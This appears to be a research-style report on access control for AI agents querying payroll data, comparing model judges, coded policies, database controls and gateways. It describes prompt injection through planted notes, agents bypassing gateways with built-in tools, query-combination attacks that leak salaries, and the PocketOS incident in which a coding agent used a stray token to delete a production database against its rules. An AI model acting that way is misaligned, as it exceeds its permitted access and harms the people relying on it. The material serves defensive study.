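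The best recent evidence on rules that need interpretation comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files. A model judge then makes a quick decision on each remaining action and reviews any it flags more slowly and carefully. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents, compared a model judge with two human reviewers on 208 cases, using four policies that left room for interpretation.

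| Test | Violations the judge missed | Harmless cases it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| *PROBE*, four policies | 9% of 43 | 73% of 165 |

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed violations, so the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. The judge in *PROBE* missed few violations largely because it flagged 77% of all cases, while the reviewers flagged 20%. A payroll judge that behaved this way would be safe but nearly useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found the opposite problem in live agents that handle transactions, where a judge missed most of the defects that human reviewers found. Those defects were faults of many kinds rather than breaches of access rules, and some became visible only over several turns of a conversation. Results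 this different suggest that a company has to measure its own judge's error rate rather than rely on one measured for another judge.

Claude Code's low rate of wrongful blocks may be hard to match for payroll. Most coding actions are plainly harmless, but nearly every query that reached the payroll judge would involve the salary column.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. To make such errors less likely, Anthropic shows the judge only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It hides the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the judge, and it hides the results of tool calls because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

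That arrangement suits a programmer who has authority over the project, but not payroll, where the analyst may be the person trying to see the salary. A payroll judge must not treat what the analyst says as permission. To apply `mask-pay`, it also has to read the results, which Claude Code's judge never receives.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks on the judge, which at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, it missed 7%, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against the latest Claude models running in auto mode. This result is weak evidence of how well the judge works, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it. Anthropic still advises people to review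 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Letting several judges vote

A company can try to reduce misses by asking several judges and blocking a request if any of them objects, as Akeyless's AI Quorum does. Suppose each judge misses a share m of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks a share b of permitted ones. If n judges make their mistakes independently, then:

**share of forbidden requests that all the judges miss = mⁿ**

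**share of permitted requests that at least one judge blocks = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ**

If three judges each miss 10% and wrongly block 3%, the panel misses 0.1³, or 0.1%, and wrongly blocks 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. Out of 1,000 permitted questions from analysts, the panel refuses about 87, while a single judge refuses 30. Many companies would accept the extra refusals in return for a hundredfold drop in misses.

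But the drop depends on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose every judge wrongly approves the same 5% of forbidden requests, perhaps because none of them detects that a filter on hiring dates leaves only one person. Each judge still misses 10% of forbidden requests overall, made up of this shared 5% and another 5% from its own errors.

| Judges | Missed, independent mistakes | Missed, half of mistakes shared | Wrongly blocked, independent mistakes |
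|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 14.1% |

If the judges share blind spots, three of them miss about 50 times as many forbidden requests as the simple calculation predicts, and adding more judges hardly helps. If they also wrongly block the same requests, the figures in the last column fall towards 3%.

Model judges do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

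**effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)**

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges at that level of correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with a different panel, whose ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Neither study tested access rules, and people often disagree about the sentence pairs that Kohli used, so judges may share fewer mistakes on a clearly worded payroll rule. Choosing different models should also help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found error correlations of 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A company should still measure how often its whole panel misses the same request, rather than calculate it from each judge's error rate.

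### Somebody has to write the code

Policy written as code avoids these errors when a request arrives, but someone must first translate the company's intentions into code. If a language model does this, it can misread those intentions while writing the policy.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave Claude 372 access rules in English and asked it to write them in Rego, the language that Formal uses. With one request per rule, Claude produced fully correct code for only 15.3% of the rules. Their own system first split each rule into parts, such as who may do what and under which condition, then checked the code and sent errors back to the model to repair. It produced fully correct code for 50.3% of the rules.

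The 15.3% is low mainly because the single request produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. Missing code is a nuisance, but somebody will notice it. Of the 77 rules that did get code, 74.0% were correct, against 90.9% for the structured system on the same rules. However, "correct" here means that the code compiled, met style checks and passed automatically generated tests, which doesn't guarantee that it matches what the rule's author meant.

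Code that runs but enforces the wrong rule is more dangerous than code that doesn't run. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that models sometimes left out a prohibition, dropped a condition, or gave a whole role the access that a rule gave to one person. With single requests, the model dropped the condition in three of the five rules that limited people to their own records. If a model dropped the five-employee minimum from the payroll rule, the policy would still compile and return correct department totals, but it would also reveal the salary of anyone who is alone in a department.

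*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote access policies for 228 real software projects from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own policy. Other models used the same material to write test requests, each with an expected answer.

| Policy language | What its rules are based on | Agreement with expected answers | Developers' own policies that failed validation |
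|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | relationships between users and objects | 98.2–99.6% | 40.6% |
| Cedar | who may do what to which resource | 82.0–86.5% | 55.7% |
| Rego | logical rules over structured data | 76.3–80.2% | 52.7% |

The ranking reflects the difficulty of the decisions more than the differences between the languages. Over 80% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while over a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The payroll rule combines a table, a column, a type of calculation, a grouping and a minimum size, so it belongs with the harder cases.

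Because the policies and the tests came from the same material, both could contain the same mistake, and a wrong policy would then pass. To check this, Mostofa and colleagues had people review 390 of the tests, who found 91.5–96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. The last column shows that people struggle with policy languages too, though not every failure came from a faulty rule. In one project, adding a missing configuration file fixed all four policy files.

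A model can also check code before anyone relies on it. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model fill in a fixed form for each of 714 sentences, and an ordinary program then turned each form into a policy rule. The rules kept the original meaning for 95.7% of the sentences. The system then translated each rule back into English, and a model judged whether the original sentence meant the same thing. Together with a few simple automatic checks, this sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In the team's earlier work, tests of a policy's structure alone caught 9.2% of the errors the team had planted.

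This seems a better job for a model judge than deciding live payroll queries. The judge has plenty of time, no analyst is trying to persuade it, and a person reviews whatever it flags before the policy takes effect. Translating a policy into the target language can still lose part of it. NIST's Policy Machine, which Habib and colleagues used for enforcement, can't check conditions, so their system stores them as comments or, in a stricter setting, leaves out any permission that has one. The payroll company would therefore get either totals for departments of every size or no totals at all.

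### The comparison that would settle the dispute

On this evidence, the payroll company should write every rule it can in code, and use a model judge only for masking notes and for questions the coded rules don't cover. It is uncertain how much the judge would add. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* compares coded rules with a model judge, but only on one kind of task, and it presents the results as an illustration rather than a ranking.

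A decisive test would give two teams the same payroll policy and the same number of hours, and have one write it in plain language and the other in code. The test would then run both versions on the same requests: ordinary questions from analysts, mistaken queries from agents, and attempts by people rewarded for learning one colleague's salary. Those people must be able to reword their requests and retry. Experts would decide the right answer to each request in advance. The test would compare a coded policy alone, a single judge using a current model, a panel of judges, and code with a judge for whatever the code can't decide. It would count the salaries revealed and the legitimate questions refused, and record how often each verdict changed when somebody repeated the request or reworded the rule.

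The data from Fei and colleagues would be a useful start, but it would need new labels. Their permissions apply to whole columns, so the same permission covers a single salary and a total of salaries. The permissions also don't account for inference, such as working out somebody's salary from an hourly wage and the hours worked.

The most informative requests would be those neither team had seen when writing its rules, because supporters of plain language expect their approach to do better there. If the coded policy refused only a few of these requests, the company could do without a live judge. If it refused many, and the judge answered them without revealing a salary to people trying hard to get one, the case for the judge would be much stronger than it is now.

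## Where the check should sit and what it costs in useful work

Whether a program or a language model applies the payroll rules, the check has to sit somewhere between the agent's decision and the salary column. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put it. A check close to the model can use the analyst's question and everything the agent has read, but the agent may be able to reach the data by another route. A check close to the data is much harder to avoid, but often has no information about the request except which credential came with it.

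### Six places to check one query

Suppose the agent has read the planted note and now tries to run `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll`. Surapani and colleagues list six places where a company could check it. From the model to the database, they are:

1. A guard beside the model examines each tool call that the model proposes. It can read the SQL and refuse to let an agent list salaries. But it doesn't know that a note prompted the query unless something supplies that history, and it never sees a query that the agent sends another way.
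2. A guard in the agent's runtime, the program that carries out the agent's steps, also has the analyst's question and the earlier results. It can notice that the analyst asked for totals and that only the note asked for names. It works within one agent framework, so a company with three frameworks needs three guards.
3. A wrapper around the database tool checks the arguments of each call, whichever model wrote them. The narrow `payroll_total` tool described earlier works this way. A wrapper can't detect hidden side effects, for example if the query calls a database function that copies rows elsewhere.
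4. A gateway, such as a broker, sees the SQL and whatever the user's token says about that user. It may not know what the analyst asked or that a note influenced the agent.
5. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent can use. It can close every route to PostgreSQL except the gateway, but it can't distinguish a query for totals from a query for names.
6. PostgreSQL checks every query that reaches it, by whatever route. It knows the tables, the columns and the database user, but not the question, and often not the analyst.

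Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. A wrapper around the email tool could block outside recipients, but it would also block outside emails the user wanted to send. Only the runtime guard can detect that the request came from an invitation, and only a check at the email service will catch a message that bypasses the runtime. They therefore recommend checks at several layers.

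An agent can bypass a check even when nobody is attacking the system. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent runtimes to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala suggests three remedies. The weakest is a script that checks the runtime's configuration for overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps every secret on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credential to use. A broker that holds the payroll credential therefore prevents a leak and makes its own rules harder to bypass.

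The check also needs meaningful input. A SQL query names the tables and columns it uses, but an agent that operates a payroll website through a browser produces only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider rules about clicks nonsensical. They point to ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because those messages show what action the clicks carry out.

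### What PostgreSQL can enforce by itself

An administrator can let a user read only certain columns, such as names and departments. In an example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user who requests a whole table that contains a forbidden column gets an error and has to list the permitted columns by name. An agent that writes `SELECT *` would have to do the same. Column permissions can't express the payroll policy, though, because a user needs permission to read salaries to add them up.

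A view can express it:

```
CREATE VIEW payroll_totals AS
    SELECT department, SUM(salary) AS total
    FROM payroll
    GROUP BY department
    HAVING COUNT(*) >= 5;
GRANT SELECT ON payroll_totals TO analysts;
```

This works because a view normally reads its underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*. The analysts need permission only for the view. Turning on the `security_invoker` setting would defeat the purpose here. PostgreSQL would then check the permissions of whoever runs the query, so analysts would need permission to read individual salaries.

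PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* warns that a view meant to hide some rows can leak them, because the database may run a function from the user's query before it applies the view's filter, and the function can print the hidden rows. Even built-in functions can leak values through their error messages. The `security_barrier` setting prevents this but sometimes makes queries much slower. A user may still learn something about the hidden data from a query's running time, or from its plan, which the `EXPLAIN` command displays. Akeyless's example of a read-only rule permits `EXPLAIN`, so a company that relies on such views should remove that permission.

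Row-level security limits which rows each user can read. If the payroll table recorded each employee's manager, this policy would let managers read only the rows of their own staff:

```
ALTER TABLE payroll ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_team ON payroll TO managers
    USING (manager = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the name of the database user that runs the query. If an administrator turns row security on but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows, which is a safe way to fail. The policy doesn't cover commands that act on a whole table, so a user with permission to run `TRUNCATE` could still empty the table.

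Row-level security can also make an agent give wrong answers. Suppose a manager of 8 engineers asks an agent for the total pay of a department of 40. PostgreSQL leaves out the 32 rows that the manager can't read and returns a total without any warning, so the agent reports the pay of 8 people as the pay of 40. Turning off `row_security` makes PostgreSQL return an error whenever a policy would remove rows. The manual suggests this for backups, and it also suits agents that calculate totals, because both go wrong when rows are left out without warning.

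These policies work only if PostgreSQL can identify the user making the request. PostgreSQL 18 can accept an OAuth token at login. The user name in the token must match the database user, unless an administrator has mapped one to the other. The agent can therefore connect as the analyst, but it then has all of the analyst's database permissions, so if the analyst can change the budget table, the agent can too.

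### Why a shared account defeats these controls

A company may instead give the agent one account, such as `payroll_agent`, to answer everyone's questions. Since `current_user` is then the same for the analyst and the head of human resources, a row policy must show individual salaries to both or to neither. If the company wants the agent to answer the head of human resources, it has to give the account full access, which the analyst then also gets through the agent.

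Row policies sometimes have no effect on the shared account, because superusers bypass them and the table's owner normally does too. An agent that logs in with the account that created the payroll table is logging in as its owner, so the policies normally won't restrict it.

Cloud platforms can have a similar gap. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, which Surapani and colleagues examined, the agent runs under a service role. Amazon checks every call against the role's permissions, but the role doesn't identify the person the agent is working for.

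Vault generates a new user name for each dynamic credential, so a query restricted by the condition `manager = current_user` would return no rows. An administrator can have Vault add each temporary user to a group such as `analysts` so that the group's policies apply, but policies that depend on an individual's name still won't work.

A broker can also log in with a shared account and switch to the analyst's role before it runs the agent's query. After the switch, PostgreSQL checks permissions as though the analyst had logged in, according to PostgreSQL's *SET ROLE*. But the shared account can switch to any role it belongs to, including one for human resources. In Greenplum, a database derived from PostgreSQL, any user can run the command that undoes the switch, according to VMware's *SET ROLE*. The broker therefore has to reject any SQL that changes the role.

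Kodathala's results show how much identity matters at a gateway. In his system, each message from a person carries a cryptographic signature, and every tool call has to cite the latest verified message. An analyst who types "the head of human resources approved this" gains no extra authority, because the signature is still the analyst's. On nine scenarios based on a live two-week test of agents, the full system blocked all nine, while a reduced version that checked each call's arguments but not who was asking blocked four. In the other five, somebody impersonated the owner to use a tool that the owner was allowed to use, and a rule that ignored identity had to allow the tool for both of them or for neither.

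Verified identity doesn't stop every attack. If the analyst asks an innocent question and the agent then obeys a planted note, the agent's query still carries the analyst's authority and is limited only by what the analyst may do.

### Four designs compared

| Design | Who holds the credential | What is checked | Whose identity the database sees | What happens if the component fails | What stays open |
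|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional secrets manager | the agent's program | whether the program may obtain the secret | a shared account or a temporary user | no new credentials; existing ones work until they expire | anything the credential permits |
| Vault's agent features | the agent's program | the person, the agent and the task, when the agent requests a credential | a temporary user | the same as above | the SQL that the agent runs afterwards |
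| Broker with rules | the broker | each query and, in some products, each result | a temporary user or the broker's account | the agent can't run queries | routes around the broker, wrong decisions, combined answers |
| Database-native controls | the agent's program or a broker | tables, columns and rows | the person, if the agent connects as that person | nobody can run queries | the purpose of a query, combined answers |

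The fifth column covers outages, but break-ins and mistakes have different effects. An intruder who takes over a broker may gain access to every system it serves, and Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats his design. An administrator who turns off row security in the database exposes every row to anyone with permission to read the table.

A company can combine these designs so that one makes up for another's errors. If the broker's temporary database users can read only the `payroll_totals` view, PostgreSQL rejects the query for names and salaries even when a model judge wrongly approves it. However, the broker can then no longer approve questions that need data outside that view.

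### The cost in time

Surapani and colleagues note that a session may involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls. They estimate that checking the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Measured delays vary more widely. The table includes Graham's plugin, which creates a database user for each approved request. Its figure for a model judge is the time of the fastest model call in Kodathala's tests, on the assumption that a judge would take as long.

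| Check | Delay per query | Delay over 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, coded rules | up to 0.03 ms | 0.003 seconds |
| Open Agent Passport, a rival system with a cloud look-up | 53 ms | 5.3 seconds |
| Graham's plugin | 108 ms | 10.8 seconds |
| Model judge | 1.1 seconds | 110 seconds |

The figure for aiAuthZ covers only the time taken to decide. A gateway on another machine adds network time, so the comparison with the cloud look-up makes aiAuthZ look faster than it would be in that setup. Kodathala took the 53 ms from a published report rather than measuring it.

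An analyst whose question takes three queries would hardly notice any of these delays except the judge's, which would add about three seconds. For an agent that runs hundreds of queries, a company might be tempted to skip the check on low-risk calls or reuse earlier decisions. Surapani and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit both shortcuts. They suggest a quick check for calls known to be safe and a full check for the rest, but nobody has yet shown how to sort calls reliably. An attacker could also flood the slow check with borderline requests until it can't keep up.

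### The cost in refused work

Kodathala tested his gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The main rule allowed payments only to known recipients. Even without a defence, the planted instructions succeeded in none of 20 trials per model, though the gateway did block seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models, because the gateway refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

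A single refusal lowered the score by 20 points, which implies that the test had only five distinct tasks. Four successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to over 99%, so the test shows that a strict list can block useful work but is too small to estimate how often. Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate under attack also fell, from 60% to 40%.

The gateway helps more when the model is worse at resisting attacks. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting it as a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. Among the models that completed the whole set, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and a model's price was a poor predictor of its rate. With the gateway, no attack succeeded, because its policy lets only the owner use the dangerous tools. As with Uppala's proxy, the rule alone guarantees that result, whichever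 model is used.

As with the refused payment, the check could block a reasonable payroll question that nobody foresaw, such as how overtime affected engineering's budget. The company can avoid some of these refusals by sending unfamiliar requests to a person for approval, which recovered some of the lost tasks in Muruaga's tests.

### The cost in attention

Approval works only if the person understands the request and has a reason to refuse a bad one. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" recreates the confused deputy problem, because the person can't see what authority they are lending. They recommend showing the operation, its target and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The person should be able to approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. For payroll, a useful prompt would show that the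 agent has asked to read 40 names with salaries after reading an employee's note.

They haven't tested whether people make better decisions with such prompts. The best measurement is still Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did even worse after 50 or more prompts. If a team of analysts generates 600 queries a day and every query goes to one reviewer, that reviewer would reach 50 prompts before the end of the first morning. Sending only 2% of the queries would produce 12 prompts a day, which a reviewer could read properly. The reviewer also has to be someone other than the analyst.

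### A test case: the deleted PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

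The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent sent one command to Railway's API and deleted the database in nine seconds. The backups also disappeared from view, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

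PocketOS's written rules against destructive actions were only instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the command itself is well documented, and both companies published it.

A guard beside the model or in the runtime could have blocked the command if it covered the shell. The runtime guard would have been better placed because it had the context that the task concerned staging and that nobody had asked for a deletion. Cursor advertised protection of this kind, and Crane complains that it didn't work. A wrapper around a Railway tool would have made no difference, since the agent wrote its own web request. A gateway would have helped only if it had held the token, because with the token in a file, the agent could go straight to Railway.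 A sandbox that hid the unrelated file, or blocked the network route to Railway, would also have stopped the deletion.

A check in Railway's API would have stopped the deletion most reliably, because the request had to pass through the API whatever tool the agent used. A rule that a token for managing domains can't delete storage would have been enough, and the API could have enforced it without information about the agent's task.

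The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be restricted to one workspace, project or even environment, though the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Those restrictions limit where a token works, but apart from permissions for third-party apps, he describes none that limit what it can do there. A token for managing domains in production might therefore still have allowed the production database to be deleted.

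Railway had a second safeguard, a 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions, but it covered only deletions made through the website. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API call on 13 April. In a Railway forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

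In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point says that an agent needs its own account with minimal permissions. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent used a token that nobody had issued to it. Short-lived credentials would have helped more. If the domain token had expired after an hour, the copy in the file would probably have been useless.

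An undo period at the cloud provider also doesn't cover deletions inside the database. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a whole section of a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and was told that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguard covers the loss of a volume. PostgreSQL's own permissions are the right way to prevent that mistake. Newer models have not removed the danger. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

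Payroll differs from the PocketOS case in two ways. A company can't undo the disclosure of a salary as it can restore a deleted table, so a delay after the event doesn't help. The rule that would have saved PocketOS needed only the token and the operation, whereas the payroll rule depends on who is asking and how the query uses the salary column. The company should put each rule as close to the data as possible, provided the check still has the facts it needs. The ban on writing to the payroll table and the view of totals belong in PostgreSQL. Masking pay figures in notes belongs in the broker, and only the runtime guard can determine whether a query came from the analyst's question or from a planted note.

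### What would settle the choice

One incident can't show which placement works best in general, and Kodathala's utility test is too small to measure how much useful work is lost to the check. A better test would run the same agent under the same payroll policy, with the check in the runtime, in the broker, in PostgreSQL and in combinations of the three. The agent's machine should resemble a real one, with a working shell and a forgotten token, because a test that closes every route around the check can't show how often agents would take one.

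The test would need many more tasks. To measure a completion rate near 80% to within d = 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of independent tasks is:

**n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246**

Surapani and colleagues also recommend that such tests report wrongful refusals, delay, the number of approvals and the effort of writing the rules. The approvals should come from people who handle them all day alongside their other work.

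If PostgreSQL's controls stopped every forbidden query and refused few legitimate ones, a company could do without a broker's rules for payroll. If those controls refused many legitimate queries that the broker answered safely, the broker would justify the delay it adds and the work of defending another system. If agents often found their way around the runtime guard, companies should use it to inform the other checks and not rely on it to stop agents.

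## Whether per-request rules hold when an agent combines queries

A broker that checks each query on its own can't detect the salary subtraction, wherever the company puts the broker, because both totals are permitted. Few studies have measured how often people get protected data out of real agents this way. An attempt could fail if the agent refuses the second question, writes the wrong query or muddles the two answers.

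### Tests on six working systems

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that answer questions from databases. Four are open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, are commercial services, and the team tested them in May 2026 with each service's default access controls.

Two of the 14 kinds of attack in the study rebuild protected data from answers that the rules permit individually. In one, the user asks each question in turn. In the other, the user gives the agent a broad goal, and the agent plans the queries and combines the results. Wang and colleagues give an example with regional tax totals that works like the salary subtraction.

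Each kind of attack had 25 test cases, with five versions of the attack each applied to five databases. The team finalized all the cases before running any, so nobody could adjust an attack after seeing it fail.

| System | Success when the user leads | Success when the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

Every system failed at least once, so the weakness isn't only theoretical. But the percentages don't measure how much protected data the attacks recovered. A case counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer, so an attack that exposed one taxpayer would count the same as one that exposed a thousand.

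Some attempts may have succeeded because the agent had a shared service account and could simply read data that the user had no right to see. According to Wang and colleagues, both attacks can exploit such an account as well as the lack of any limit on combined answers, and the results don't distinguish between the two causes.

The study also didn't put a broker with per-request rules in front of the agents. The open-source agents worked on SQLite databases, which have no user accounts or column permissions, so the database couldn't reject a query based on who sent it. A payroll company with a well-configured broker would be better protected, but the broker would still allow both totals.

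### What 25 cases can show

With 25 cases, each one is worth four percentage points. The 4% for Databricks is a single case, and the 12% for BigQuery is three. If the cases were independent random samples of possible attacks, the 95% confidence intervals would be:

| Successes out of 25 | Measured rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.1–20% |
| 3 | 12% | 3–31% |
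| 11 | 44% | 24–65% |

The figures therefore show that Databricks resists these attacks better than the most exposed open-source agent, but not that it resists them better than BigQuery. The uncertainty is wider than the table suggests, because a version that fails on one database will often fail on the other four. Wang and colleagues also chose the versions to cover different methods, not as a random sample.

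An agent can have a low rate of rule-breaking because it refused or because it couldn't do the work. Databricks blocked most attempts to make it break its rules, and in many of those cases it cited the relevant policy, which is real protection. DataInterpreter often failed to connect the task to the database at all, so its low rates are weak evidence that it is safe. They may also account for the bottom of the open-source range. If its developers fixed the connection, it could become both more useful and more vulnerable.

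### Four models in the same agent

Wang and colleagues also ran DB-GPT with four different language models, keeping the rest of the agent the same.

| Model | Success when the user leads | Success when the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |

The choice of model matters when the agent plans the queries. Attacks succeeded in ten of 25 cases with DeepSeek-V3.2, and in one or two with each of the other models. A likely reason for the lower rates is that the purpose of a broad goal is clear from one message, so a careful model can recognise it and refuse. However, the published rates don't include the reason each attack failed, and some models may just have planned badly.

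The difference is smaller when the user leads, and with so few cases the order of the first three models could be due to chance. The user-led results are more worrying for payroll, because an analyst who asks for one reasonable total, and later for another, never has to state a purpose. Newer models have since replaced all four, but a better model may not help much here, because the attack needs only correct answers to ordinary questions.

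Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents stop following a rule once a long session has filled their working memory with other material. This happened in 24% of cases on BigQuery, in none on Databricks and in up to 64% on the open-source agents. Per-request rules are more reliable here than instructions to the agent, because a broker that applies its rule afresh to every query doesn't rely on the agent's memory.

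### A study in which later turns added little

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* suggests otherwise. It tracked one protected fact in each of 970 simulated runs where several agents worked on a task together, and recorded when the fact was first revealed, which happened in 311 runs.

| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
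| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60% of the disclosures came in the second and third turns, and 22% came in the last ten. If database agents behaved the same way, a control on the first few answers would catch most leaks, but catching the late ones would still take a long memory. The timing also depends partly on the script, because the researchers wrote each later turn to one of several fixed types. Agents disclosed the fact in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, and in no more than 3% of the turns of any other type.

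The study also checked directly whether anybody could reconstruct the fact from messages that didn't contain it. It made 179,098 checks on single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents. A model judge flagged 550 apparent cases, and human reviewers rejected all of them. The paper warns that other data or strategies might give a different result. It also cites earlier work by Patil and colleagues, in which an attacker did combine harmless answers from several agents to learn things none of them had stated.

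The zero is convincing for the setting studied, but the most important difference with payroll is that an analyst can choose the second query after seeing the first answer. Two totals can reveal an exact salary even if neither mentions it. In the study, agents leaked a fact by repeating it to an unauthorised agent, which only read the messages it received and never chose what to ask. Clues left in ordinary messages rarely combine to reveal a fact so exactly.

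### Training a model to consider earlier answers

The agent's own model could keep track of earlier queries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, trained two small models to consider the conversation so far before writing any SQL. Each model receives the database structure, the privacy rules in plain language, the earlier questions and queries, and the new question. It reasons about whether another answer, combined with the earlier answers, would break a rule, then either refuses or writes the query.

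Such conversations are scarce, so the team used a larger model to generate unsafe ones that followed nine patterns, and harmless counterparts in which the queries that completed the leak were changed. Training on these pairs should teach a model to detect what the queries reveal together, not just whether they mention a sensitive column.

The table gives the share of cases that each model correctly judged safe or unsafe.

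| Model | ShieldSQL | SecureSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions only | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 81.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 79.1% | 60.2% |

Training improved both models enough to outscore a much larger one. But ShieldSQL comes from the same process as the training data, with some manual refinement, so the models had been trained on very similar cases. SecureSQL is the fairer test because another team built it. Random guessing would score about 50% on it, so 64% is a modest result. The trained Llama model caught only 45–61% of the unsafe SecureSQL requests, depending on their type.

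Liu and colleagues also calculated a reliability score that adds points for correct SQL and deducts them for mistakes, including wrongful refusals. The score rose with training but stayed below zero for both models on both sets of questions.

The results for individual patterns are more encouraging. On ShieldSQL, the trained Llama model caught 96% of attacks based on complementary queries and 80% of those that inferred protected facts from totals and other summaries. A conventional program that analysed the structure of the correct SQL did nearly as well, catching 88% and 80%. The trained model's main advantage was that it refused fewer harmless conversations, about 16% compared with about 40% for the program.

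For payroll totals, query auditing remains the better tool. A trained model is more promising where no exact check exists, such as for a series of questions about employees' notes. But the company would need a model it can train itself, which rules out many commercial models.

### No limit tied to the task

A company looking to buy a session limit will find few options. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanism, including OAuth, role-based and attribute-based access control, information-flow control and sandboxes, with seven requirements for authorising agents. One requirement is that the task should limit the total information an agent gathers, as well as its access to each tool. Eight of the ten families did not meet this requirement at all, while information-flow control and provenance tokens (signed records of where an action came from) met it partially. At least one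 family substantially met each of the other six requirements.

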